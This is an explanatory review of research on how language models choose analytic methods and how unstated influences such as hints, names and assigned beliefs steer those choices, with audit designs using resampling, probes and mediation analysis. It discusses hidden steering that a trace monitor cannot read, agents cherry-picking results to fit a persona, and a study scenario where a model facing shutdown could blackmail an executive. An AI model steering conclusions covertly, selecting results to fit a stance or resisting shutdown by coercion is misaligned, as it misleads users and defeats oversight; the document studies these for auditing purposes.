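During training on forward solutions, the share of problems that a model solved on a single attempt kept rising. The share it solved at least once in many attempts rose and then fell, because the model increasingly took the same branch every time. By the end, it gave a high probability to the branch it took, whether right or wrong, so a model's confidence at a fork is poor evidence that it had grounds for its choice. Reverse solutions produced nearly perfect results, and explained solutions also prevented the decline. Besides justifying the branch, the explanations carried out the search for it by listing what the target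 depends on, so this experiment can't show whether a reason alone would have helped.

Without an explanation to learn from, the models relied on irrelevant features of the prompt. Shuffling the order of the definitions, which doesn't change the problem, could make a model take the other branch. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar weakness in distilled reasoning models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote a short trace and answered 116. When the researchers made the trace begin with "Okay", the model checked its work at length and reached the correct answer, 146. But on an easy question, the same opening led a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write a long trace and wrongly conclude that the capital of Greece is Thessaloniki.

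Hou and Tang's experiments come closer to a method-sensitive question, because their puzzles have several correct answers. In each puzzle, the model assigns five entities to five values, and a list of exclusions leaves two, four or six valid solutions. The models gave one of the solutions far more often than chance would predict. Their answers often matched a simple search that fills in the entity with the fewest remaining values first, tries the values in the order the prompt states them, and stops at the first complete solution. When Hou and Tang reversed the stated order of the values, the share of answers that matched the search's new first solution rose by 38 to 42 percentage points. Two different models also favoured the same solution on 63% to 81% of the puzzles, against about 30% if one of them had chosen at random. Agreement from a second model is therefore weak evidence that an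 answer doesn't depend on the method.

Models can also choose a method for good reasons. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave models a table of trials and a logical rule, and asked which two variables determined the outcome. A model can test each pair of variables against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each trial rules out. The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables, and moved towards elimination as the number grew.

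The shift was weaker for rules where elimination works less well. With 16 variables, for example, there are 120 possible pairs. After a positive trial with 8 variables on, 28 pairs remain possible if the rule requires both variables in the pair to be on, but 64 remain if it requires exactly one. The Qwen models almost never used elimination for exactly-one rules.

The structure of a problem can therefore guide the choice of method, but it left much of the variation unexplained. The best statistical model Hu and colleagues fitted used the number of possible pairs and the number of trials, and had a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 0 means no improvement over a constant guess. It omitted the type of rule, which would explain some of the remaining variation. The labels also came from another language model, which matched human labels 86% of the time.

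These findings are compatible with the fork experiments. In Hu and colleagues' task, one method often takes less work than the other, so the problem itself favours that method. Nothing comparable favours the firm's record over the team's, so the order of the information or a stray word could determine which one the model uses.

### Early and gradual commitment

Resampling can only find a choice that the text influences. If the model has settled on a method before it writes anything, every continuation will use that method, even when resampling starts at the first sentence, and the commitment point will lie in the prompt.

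Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early choices in a simple yes-or-no decision, whether a model calls an external tool such as a weather service. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). Just before the first word of reasoning, the probe could already distinguish cases where the model would call a tool from cases where it wouldn't. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, was over 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks.

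A probe could predict the decision before the model had made it, because some prompts offered no suitable tool and the probe could learn to recognise them. The researchers therefore changed the activations by adding or subtracting the average difference between the two kinds of case. At the strongest setting, this flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change (the abstract gives the lower end as 7%). A change of similar size in an unrelated direction flipped none.

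The models' reasoning often changed to fit. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it could not play music. The altered model reasoned that the right action must be to set the volume to 100.

This supports the idea that something other than the written reasoning can drive a choice. It is weaker evidence that the model had already chosen at the start, because the researchers kept applying the change while the model wrote. The probe also became less accurate early in the trace before it recovered. Choosing between two statistical models may work differently from choosing whether to call a tool.

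When a model commits to an answer rather than a tool call, the timing depends on the difficulty of the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer from a partial trace. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes were accurate almost from the beginning, well before a monitor reading the text could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but by only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder questions the model formed its answer roughly as it wrote.

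Hou and Tang saw gradual commitment in their puzzles too. They took 24 traces from each of three models, cut them at different points, and measured the share of continuations from each cut that ended in the original solution. The median share first reached 90% between 40% and 80% of the way through the trace, depending on the model and the number of solutions. It rose by 11 to 44 percentage points around the first place where the model tried out an assignment, with a line such as "Suppose E4 = V2". Hou and Tang call this analysis exploratory.

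A model can commit to a method early even if it commits to an answer late. A model that follows the same search order from its first line has already fixed its method, but its answer stays open until the search ends. In a long data analysis, the method could likewise be fixed many pages before the answer is predictable, while in the project example only a single division separates the two points. This is another reason to label methods and answers separately when resampling.

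### Whether the model can see where a method leads

An unstated influence can guide the choice of method towards a favoured answer only if the model has some idea which method gives that answer. This arguably limits hidden steering to consequences the model can work out without writing them down. A model produces each token (a word or part of a word) in a single pass through its network, so to favour a sentence because of where it leads, it has to make the connection within one pass. If it worked out the consequences in writing, a monitor could read them.

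How much protection this gives depends on how much work it takes to get from the method to its answer. The project example takes almost none. The prompt contains both counts, and it takes no written work to see that 12 out of 20 is more than half and 30 out of 100 is less.

The argument has some support over longer distances. Nguyen and colleagues' models had to pick a branch ten steps before its end, and they picked wrong branches with high confidence, although much larger models might do better. The GPQA-Diamond results also suggest that even DeepSeek-R1 has not settled on an answer to a hard question when it starts. In Miao and colleagues' study of data analysis, AI agents with opposite prior beliefs differed only slightly in their first round of results, as one would expect if they could not predict what each analysis would show.

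But a model can steer without calculating anything ahead of time. Rules of thumb may be enough, since an experienced analyst can guess that adding control variables will probably shrink an association. A model can also try a method, see the result and then find a reason to change. One of Miao and colleagues' agents, for instance, turned to the variation within each country only after finding a negative association in the pooled data. Switching methods this way leaves the rejected result in the record, where an auditor can find it.

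Small influences can also add up. If each of thirty sentences is slightly more likely to favour one answer, together they can shift the final answer, even if the model can only weakly predict each sentence's effect. Transplant experiments, which copy the start of an influenced trace into a prompt without the influence, suggest that these effects do accumulate.

The limit also changes as models improve. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek models of different sizes on MMLU-Redux and found that a probe could read the final answer at the start of the trace more accurately in larger models. The probe began near chance on the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but could read the 671-billion-parameter model's answer almost immediately. OpenAI's disclosure about what GPT-6 Astra can do without a chain of thought suggests the same trend. Models may no longer need to write out calculations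 that once had to appear in the text, which would remove the protection those calculations gave against hidden steering.

Steering requires a model to predict what several rival methods would give and choose between them. Neither finding measures this ability, since both concern reaching a single answer without writing out the steps. Steering could be harder than that, because it involves several calculations, or easier, because the model only needs to know which side of the threshold each method's answer falls on.

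An auditor can test whether the model could have foreseen where each method would lead on a particular question. The auditor turns reasoning off, or limits the reply to one line, then gives the model the question and the name of one legitimate method and asks it to guess the answer that method would give. The auditor repeats this for every method on the list and compares the guesses with the real results. If the guesses fall on the correct side of the threshold much more often than chance, the model could have foreseen the results, so the auditor should not be reassured if the trace shows no such calculation.

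## Testing whether an unstated influence picked the method

Resampling can show where a model settled on its method, but not why it chose that one. To find out whether something unstated drove the pick, the auditor has to change that thing and see whether the picks change too:

1. Choose one detail that should not affect the choice of method, and write two versions of the prompt that differ only in that detail.
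2. Sample many traces under each version.
3. Label the method in every trace, using the list of legitimate methods plus "other".
4. Compare how often each method appears under the two versions.
5. Compare the answers, both overall and among traces that use the same method.

In the project example, one version of the prompt could say that the manager is keen on the project, and the other could leave out the manager's view. Mentioning that the team has a new planning system would not work, because that is a reason to prefer the team's record. An expert's opinion is a borderline case, because a model may reasonably give it some weight and mention it in the trace. The auditor should therefore count the traces that give the detail as a reason, but not delete them. Only one version of the prompt can produce such traces, so deleting them would leave two groups that are not comparable.

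Almost any change of wording can slightly change how often a model picks each method, as Hou and Tang's reordered puzzles showed. To measure how large such shifts normally are, a tester can add a third version with an equally irrelevant detail that favours neither answer, such as the manager's travel plans.

The number of traces determines how small an effect the test can detect. If a method's share rises from 40% to 70% with 100 traces per version, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. To detect a 5-point shift near 50% in four out of five attempts, an auditor needs about 1,600 traces per version. An auditor who tests twenty irrelevant details at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm, and so should repeat any positive result on fresh traces.

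### How much of the effect goes through the method

A detail can change the answer by changing which method the model picks, or by changing what the model concludes with a given method. Let u = 1 stand for the prompt with the keen manager and u = 0 for the neutral one. The probability of an answer a is then the sum over all methods m:

P(a | u) = Σ_m P(m | u) × P(a | m, u)

The total effect of u is P(a | u=1) − P(a | u=0). To split it, imagine a model that picks methods as it does for the keen manager but carries them out as it does under the neutral prompt. Its probability of giving answer a is Σ_m P(m | u=1) × P(a | m, u=0). Adding this term to the total effect and subtracting it again gives two parts:

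- Through the method: Σ_m [P(m | u=1) − P(m | u=0)] × P(a | m, u=0)
- Remainder: Σ_m P(m | u=1) × [P(a | m, u=1) − P(a | m, u=0)]

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, derived this kind of split and illustrated it with sex discrimination in hiring. The first part is how much the hiring of men would change if men had the same qualifications as women but employers still treated them as men. For the auditor, the analogous quantity is how many more projects the model would approve if only its choice of records changed.

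Suppose method A uses the team's record and method B uses the firm's. The table shows a neutral prompt and three ways a keen manager might affect the model. All the figures are invented.

| Prompt | Share of traces using A | Approval with A | Approval with B | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | 90% | 20% | 48% |
| Keen, only the picks change | 70% | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Keen, B also becomes more lenient | 70% | 90% | 30% | 72% |
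| Keen, A becomes stricter | 70% | 60% | 20% | 48% |

In the second row, approval rises by 21 points. A's share of runs rises by 30 points and B's falls by 30, so the change in method accounts for 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.21, the whole effect. In the third row, approval rises by 24 points. The change in method still accounts for 21 of them. The other 3 arise because the model uses B on 30% of runs and approves 10 points more often on those runs (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03).

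The last row shows why the auditor should compare the methods even if the answers don't change. The influence adds 21 points through the method and takes away 21 points (0.7 × 0.3) within method A, so a test of the approval rate alone would not detect it.

The split also depends on which change comes first. If the auditor changes the approval rates before the picks, the third row gives 6 points within the methods and 18 through them, instead of 3 and 21, because B's extra leniency now counts on the 60% of runs that use B under the neutral prompt. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, recommend choosing the order by the question. An auditor asking whether any of the effect goes through the method should change the approval rates first, which gives 18. If the auditor takes that for granted and asks whether there is any other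 route, the formula above applies. For a plain description, the paper recommends giving both results, so the auditor would report that 18 to 21 of the 24 points go through the method.

None of this identifies which traces the influence changed. Of every 100 traces for the keen manager, 70 use the team's record, but about 40 of those would probably have done so anyway.

### A limit on what the method can carry

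The answer range limits the first part, the one through the method. This range, r, is the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates of any method under the neutral prompt. The methods' shares always add up to 100%, so if some methods gain a total share of s, others lose the same amount. The gain adds at most s times the highest rate, and the loss subtracts at least s times the lowest. The first part therefore cannot exceed s × r, and by the same argument it cannot fall below −s × r.

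In the example, s is 0.3 and r is 0.7, so the limit is 21 points. The effect reaches that limit because there are only two methods. If the 30 points had moved from B to a third method with an approval rate of 50%, the effect would have been 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 9 points.

This lets the auditor rule out some cases early. If the approval rates of all the methods lie within 4 points of one another, even a complete switch of method can move approval by at most 4 points. The range must include every method the model uses, even those that competent people would reject. It is also a range of approval rates, not of estimates. The estimates in the project example run only from 30% to 60%, but a model that applied the 50% threshold without mistakes would always reject with one record and always approve with the other, so r would be 100 points.

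### Moving influenced reasoning into a neutral prompt

The imaginary model in the derivation, which picks a method under one prompt and reaches its conclusion under the other, has no counterpart in research on people because, as Pearl points out, a patient who has had a treatment can't go back to being untreated. But an experimenter can take the reasoning a language model wrote under one prompt and have the model continue it under another.

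Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The influence was a hint in favour of a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and the researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then followed three steps:

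1. Cut the trace after its first sentence, its second sentence and so on to the end.
2. Put each piece at the start of the model's reasoning in a prompt that contained the question but no hint.
3. Sampled 100 continuations from each piece and counted how many gave the hinted answer.

The transplanted text made the hinted answer more likely even though the hint was gone, and the model did not immediately reverse this shift. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the trace instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint also made the model reconsider less often, judging by the word "Wait", which often opens a correction in these models' traces and appeared 30% less often with a hint.

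Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, because the hint slightly shifts many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack. If an answer starts with a 10% chance and each of 20 sentences multiplies its odds by 1.15, its chance is about 11% after the first sentence and about 65% after the twentieth.

The gradual climb is weaker evidence about the hint than it looks. The researchers chose only traces that ended in the hinted answer, so the share was bound to be high near the end, whatever caused the climb. The same shape appears without hints. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut traces on mathematics problems at every step and sampled 50 continuations from each cut. When a small Qwen model in its reasoning mode got a problem wrong, the probability of its wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%.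 With the reasoning mode off, sudden rises were somewhat more common than gradual ones when Qwen models got problems wrong. A better control for the transplant experiment would be unhinted traces that ended in the same wrong answer. If their curves climbed just as steadily, the shape would reflect how this model reasons in general rather than how hints work.

A strong influence can also settle the answer before the reasoning starts. Du and colleagues gave the same small model 100 anecdotes whose authors most readers judged to be in the wrong, and added a cue that the author was not in the wrong. The cue raised the model's agreement with that answer from 37% to 95%. The share of traces with at least one step that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 points fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it.

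The two results are compatible. Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt while they resampled, so it could keep pushing every continuation towards the same answer. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so their curves measure only its influence through the text already written. The influences also differed in strength. The cue about the anecdotes almost always changed the answer, while hints usually don't. Macar and colleagues take the hints' frequent failure as a sign that the model is reasoning, though in a biased way, and not just justifying an answer it already has.

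Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, swapped complete traces to measure how much of a hint's effect went through the trace and how much bypassed it. They gave a model the hinted question with a trace written without the hint, and then the plain question with a trace written under the hint. In three small models, traces that never mentioned a professor's hint still raised the probability of the hinted answer on every dataset. The split between the two routes depended on the kind of hint. Most of the effect bypassed the trace when the answer appeared in the prompt's metadata, but more of it went through the trace when black squares marked the suggested answer. For Qwen-3-32B in reasoning mode, the metadata hint had a negative effect through the trace, so the two routes worked against each other, as in the last row of the table above.

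Their two figures both use the unhinted condition as their baseline, so they need not add up to the total effect. In the third row of the table, the same approach would give 21 points through the method and 6 within the methods. These sum to 27, but the total effect is 24.

### Small shifts in how a model judges a résumé

Names on job applications are a more realistic influence than a planted hint. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, changing only the name on the résumé to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They used eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, averaging 46% in favour of an interview, and sampled 500 traces for each résumé and type of name. Such traces almost never mention ethnicity or gender.

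The researchers sampled one new continuation from every sentence and sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 groups with similar meanings. They measured each group's effect as the average change in the rate of yes answers after the model wrote a sentence from it. Sentences that favour an interview tended to appear more often for the Black woman than for the white man (correlation 0.25). In a separate regression, the presence or absence of 16 kinds of sentence accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference between these two candidates across the résumés. The regression result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

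The 77.5% figure needs some caution because the regression did not use the resampled continuations, so it shows only which sentences correlate with the decision. Macar and colleagues note elsewhere that "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a refusal 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text has already determined the outcome. If the 16 kinds included sentences like that, the share would be too high. A percentage of a total effect is also unstable when the total is small, which may be true of the three résumés without a significant result.

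These are sentences, not whole methods, and neither study labelled the methods. The nearest thing to a choice of method is the line "But the question is whether to interview", which appears in similar words for all eight résumés. Macar and colleagues interpret it as a reminder that an interview is not yet a job offer, so the standards need not be too high. Reading the question this way favours yes. The line raised the rate of yes answers by 1.2 to 7.5 points, depending on the résumé, and for six of the eight résumés it appeared more often when the candidate was the Black woman.

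None of the sentences the researchers list as most influential changed the rate by more than 7.5 points on average, which makes it unlikely that a single pick was decisive. If one of those sentences appeared in 50% of one candidate's traces and 60% of the other's (invented figures), a 7.5-point effect would account for less than 1 point of the difference between the candidates' rates. Effects also depended on context. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the rate by 2.7 points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised it for four others.

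The two studies suggest that the influence works through many small nudges more than through one decisive choice of method, but they don't establish what happens on method-sensitive questions. The MMLU questions have one right answer, and a decision about an interview rarely depends on a single comparison the way the manager's does. Averaging over a group of sentences can also hide a few traces in which one sentence decided the answer. To tell the two patterns apart on a given question, an auditor can transplant influenced traces into the neutral prompt. If the influence works through a single choice, the share of influenced answers should jump at the commitment point and stay level afterwards. If it works through nudges, the share should keep rising among traces that have already settled on the same method.

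### Mislabelled methods

The split relies on correct labels, and random errors make the method look less important than it is. The language model that labelled methods for Hu and colleagues disagreed with human labels 14% of the time. Suppose a labeller confuses A and B at that rate in the second row of the table, where the whole effect goes through the method. A's measured share then rises from 43% to 64%, instead of from 40% to 70%. The measured approval rates under the neutral prompt are 76% for A and 27% for B, because each group contains some traces that belong in the other. The measured effect through the method is about 11 points instead of 21, and the other 10 points are wrongly counted in the remainder.

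*Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* reports the same bias in simulations with a continuous intermediate variable. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that researchers have given much less attention to such errors than to common causes.

Errors that depend on the answer can do the opposite. If a labeller sees that an unclear trace ends in an approval and guesses from this that the model used the team's record, the method will seem to explain the approval. If the labeller goes entirely by the answer, the whole effect will appear to go through the method, even if the model's picks never changed. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), even a language model that labels 95% of texts correctly can bias the results by any amount if its errors are related to the variables under study.

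Overall agreement can also hide poor performance on a rare category. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide whether traces mentioned the hint, and it agreed with their labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of all the traces that did. They therefore repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

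The auditor can reduce these problems by removing the final answer and any reference to the manager before labelling. If the trace makes the method clear early, the labeller needs only the text up to that point. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends checking a sample by hand without looking at the outcome, measuring the errors separately in each subgroup and correcting the estimates. For the manager's question, the subgroups would be the combinations of prompt version and assigned label. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares several ways of using such a sample. Estimates from the hand-labelled traces alone are unbiased but imprecise. Replacing the machine's labels only in the hand-labelled traces leaves the errors in all the others. Statistical corrections use the hand-labelled traces to estimate the bias in the rest. These corrections mainly reduce false positives and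 can still miss real effects.

### Common causes of the method and the answer

The auditor decides which prompt the model receives, so the change in method shares and the total change in answers are both fair comparisons. Comparing approval rates between methods isn't fair, because the model chooses the method itself and something earlier in the trace may affect both that choice and the answer.

Suppose half the traces under the neutral prompt open optimistically and half open cautiously. After an optimistic opening, the model uses the team's record 80% of the time and approves 80% of the time, whichever record it uses. After a cautious opening, both figures are 20%. Approval is then 68% among traces that use the team's record and 32% among the others, even though the choice of record has no effect on the answer. If a keen manager raises the share of optimistic openings from 50% to 75%, use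 of the team's record and approval both rise by 15 points. The formula wrongly attributes 0.15 × 0.36, or about 5 points, of the rise in approval to the choice of record.

According to Pearl, the split is valid when the auditor can group the traces by features that neither the influence nor the method affects, so that within each group the choice of method is unrelated to the answer each method would give. When a test covers many questions, the question itself is such a feature, because its difficulty can affect both the method and the answer. The auditor should therefore calculate the split for each question and average the results.

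Grouping does not help with the optimistic openings, because the manager's mood changes how often they occur. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart explain that the data cannot identify the split when the influence itself alters a common cause, and they describe a different quantity that can often still be measured. For the manager's question, the auditor would assign each run a method at random, in the proportions observed under one version of the prompt or the other, and compare the approval rates. Random assignment removes the link between the opening and the record. In the example, both records would then lead to approval on 50% of neutral runs, and the effect through the method would correctly come out as zero. These effects no longer have to add up to the total, because they measure what would happen if someone set the methods, not how the original effect came about.

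### Forced methods and chosen methods

Random assignment makes the model use a method it might not have picked. The auditor may have to do this anyway, since the formula requires an approval rate under the neutral prompt for every method, including any that the model uses only when the manager is keen. But a model may treat an assigned method differently from one it chose itself.

Macar and colleagues compared inserted and resampled text in a scenario where a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and could blackmail the executive in charge. They added sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or another option. They wrote the inserted sentences by hand or took them from other traces. To get the resampled ones, they let the model continue from the same place many times and kept continuations that began with a sentence of the intended meaning.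 Inserted sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated it. The model ignored 25% to 28% of the inserted sentences, but only 11% of the resampled ones.

The pattern reversed on mathematics problems. The model ignored 32% of the resampled sentences, compared with 9% of the handwritten ones and 22% to 24% of those from other traces. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context. An auditor therefore can't assume that forcing a method always understates its effect. The comparison also didn't test whole methods, which may be harder to ignore than single sentences.

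The auditor can estimate the approval rate for the firm's record by cutting neutral traces just before the commitment point, letting the model continue, and keeping the runs in which it turns to the firm's record by itself. These continuations are natural, and because the earlier text is held constant, an optimistic opening can no longer explain the difference between the records. The auditor needs many continuations if the model rarely turns to the firm's record. At a rate of 2%, collecting 50 examples takes about 2,500.

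If the model almost never picks a method, the auditor has to name it in the prompt. But the instruction "use the firm's record" may itself influence the model, because it can suggest that the manager expects a rejection. To check for this, the auditor can take a method that the model also picks unprompted and, from the same starting text, compare the approval rate when the model chooses it with the rate when the prompt requires it. If the two rates differ widely, the figures for methods that the model used only when told to are weak evidence.

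## How often the method moves the conclusion in data analysis

Researchers have measured the effect of method choice most closely in data analysis, where every analysis produces a script that others can rerun with one choice changed. In most of these experiments, they told AI agents what to believe or look for and picked datasets that leave room for disagreement. The percentages therefore apply to those set-ups, not to ordinary use.

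For comparison, human analysts have also reached different conclusions from the same data. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the football data on red cards and skin tone. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias against darker-skinned players and 9 did not. In 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues reported that 73 teams had used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

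It is less clear whether the analysts' beliefs explain such differences. Bertran and colleagues note that prior beliefs were only weakly associated with results in both studies. But when George Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the immigration study in 2026, they found that teams tended to produce estimates that matched their own views on immigration policy.

The answer depends partly on whether one compares estimates or conclusions. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) sorted 71 of the human teams into thirds by their views on immigration. The average estimate was −0.013 standard deviations in the most anti-immigration third and −0.001 in the middle third. Yet in each of these two groups, only 2 of 24 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

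The human teams already held their views, so differences in training could explain some of the gap in their estimates. With AI agents, a researcher can assign the belief and hold everything else constant.

### Agents with opposite beliefs

Miao and colleagues did this with personas, which are short instructions that give a model a role or a prior belief. They chose four questions on which human researchers had already disagreed. Three concerned the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health and of social media on teenagers' mental health. The fourth was whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influences body mass index. Each question had two opposing personas, with 20 agents per persona. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and followed the same procedure:

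1. Fit ten statistical models to the data and record the results.
2. Review all the results so far, and fit ten more models. Repeat until there have been ten rounds.
3. Choose one of the 100 models as the main finding.

One persona wanted much tougher immigration laws and the other much looser ones. Both prompts asked for a rigorous analysis without asking for a particular result. But they also told the agent to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible and important, and every round began by telling the agent to recall its perspective.

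The average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. Among 42 human teams with a known position, the difference was 2.8 points, so the agents' gap was 72% of the human one before rounding. The agents' estimates also differed by persona in the expected direction on the other three questions.

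To test whether the gap required a real relationship in the data, the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year. The gap shrank to 0.8 points but did not disappear. Shuffling breaks any real link but leaves some chance associations, and the agents' choices determined which of these they reported.

These results include only analyses that passed a review for major errors. A different AI model passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. The ForkSCOPE paper credits this figure to Bertran and colleagues, but it comes from Miao and colleagues. The researchers also had three people with PhD-level training in statistics review each of 40 analyses, and at least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of them, or 78%.

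The expert reviewers read a summary of each analysis's variables, sample and statistical method, without the result, and judged whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis. That test is close to the definition of a legitimate method. However, the reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the average reviewer passed only 69% of the analyses. Some of the methods behind the gap are therefore open to dispute.

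The summaries also left out the other 99 models. A reviewer could judge whether the reported analysis was defensible, but not whether the agent had picked it for its result.

### How one defensible choice tilts the sign

On the immigration question, the choice between measuring immigration as a stock or a flow mattered most. The stock is the share of a country's residents who were born abroad. The flow is how many people have recently moved in, often minus those who have left. A country that took in many people decades ago and few since has a high stock and a low flow.

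A researcher can answer "How does immigration affect support for welfare?" using either the stock or the flow of immigrants, because the question doesn't specify which. The stock suits someone who thinks living alongside a large immigrant population shapes attitudes, and the flow suits someone who thinks people respond to recent arrivals.

Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 models that passed review, including some from agents with no assigned belief. Overall, 71% of the models gave a negative estimate. After adjustment for the other choices, using a stock multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, and using a flow multiplied them by 5.3. If the odds were otherwise even, the chance of a positive estimate would be 10% with a stock and 84% with a flow.

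The pro-immigration agents used flows more often than the anti-immigration agents and stocks less often. More generally, the agents favored choices that tended to support their assigned belief (rank correlation 0.72). No single choice determined the sign of the estimate, but a statistical model could predict it well from the description of an analysis alone. In pairs of analyses with one positive and one negative estimate, the model ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time.

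Agents did not always move towards the result their persona favoured. For example, the pro-immigration agent that turned to the variation within each country chose an adjustment that made a positive estimate slightly less likely across the whole collection. The agent may have been trying to avoid an unwelcome result without knowing what result the new method would give.

An analysis can also use both measures together. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually put stock and flow in the same model, while OpenAI's Codex usually tested them separately. None of the 342 human-built models in their sample used both as main variables. Including both changes the question again, because the stock estimate then compares countries with different stocks but the same flow.

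### Before and after the first results

At the end of round 1, agents with opposite personas had nearly identical average estimates on all four questions. Their estimates diverged as they saw results and decided what to try next. The gap widened further when each agent chose its main finding, which in every case was closer to the assigned belief than the average model in round 10.

Miao and colleagues call these two stages exploration and selection, and both contributed substantially. Selection alone can produce a gap. Suppose two agents fit the same 100 models, of which 70 give negative estimates and 30 give positive ones. If one agent reports its strongest negative result and the other its strongest positive result, they will reach opposite conclusions.

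A model that picks a method once, before it has any result, is in the same position as these agents at the start of round 1. Their near agreement suggests that a belief has little effect on the answer when the model can't tell what result each method will give.

The evidence for this is indirect. Each round 1 figure is an average over ten models, and the prompt told agents to vary their outcomes, measures and statistical methods. The average could hide a difference in which analysis each agent would have run if allowed only one. A more direct test would be to have agents with opposite beliefs each commit to one analysis before opening the data, then compare the results.

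The finding is also not very reassuring when the model can foresee the answers, as in the project example, or works out several results within one trace before choosing a method.

### The same experiment on newer models

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts and corrected data. It compared z-statistics, which divide each estimate by its standard error. A negative gap between the two groups means that the anti-immigration agents reported more negative results than the pro-immigration agents, as their personas would suggest.

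| Experiment | Anti-immigration agents with a significant negative result | Pro-immigration agents with a significant positive result | Average gap in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 | −4.2 |
| Repeat, Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
| Repeat, Sonnet 5.5 | None | None | 0.4 |
| Repeat, GPT-6-Luna | None | None | 0.2 |

The gap reappeared on the original model and disappeared on two newer ones. The correction to the data can't explain the difference between models, because all three repeats used the corrected version. The 72% figure therefore describes Sonnet 4.6 under these instructions, and an auditor should not assume it applies to a current model.

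Alizadeh and colleagues had already found that giving agents a prior belief had little effect on their answers to the same question. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt to act as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. For both agents, the average estimate moved from −0.008 standard deviations with the neutral prompt to −0.007 with the belief prompt. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 2 runs with the neutral prompt and 5 with the belief prompt, and Codex did so in 3 and 4.

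With 20 runs per prompt, these counts can't rule out a moderate effect. The rise from 10% to 25% for Claude Code has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The average estimate covers every model an agent fitted, so it would also miss any bias in the agent's choice of which results to emphasise.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the stated belief changed the agents' methods but not their answers. Claude Code, for example, included Italy about 38 percentage points more often, and Codex adjusted for both country and year 28 points more often. But no individual shift was statistically detectable, and the two agents' shifts were unrelated, so much of the apparent change in methods could be ordinary variation between runs.

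### Stated beliefs and explicit instructions

Bertran and colleagues separated believing a hypothesis from trying to support it. They ran four older models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family on three datasets: the football data, a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and a US election survey used to study television news and political views. Agents received one of five personas:

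- The sceptical persona suspected that the hypothesis was false.
- The neutral persona had no stated expectation.
- The enthusiastic persona was convinced that the hypothesis was true.
- The confirmation-seeking persona had to search for the strongest defensible evidence in its favour.
- The strongly confirmation-seeking persona had to treat maximising that evidence as its main objective.

An AI auditor read the full transcripts of 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 of them (67%). The strongly confirmation-seeking persona declared the hypothesis supported more often than the sceptical one, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The difference between the sceptical and enthusiastic personas was modest by comparison.

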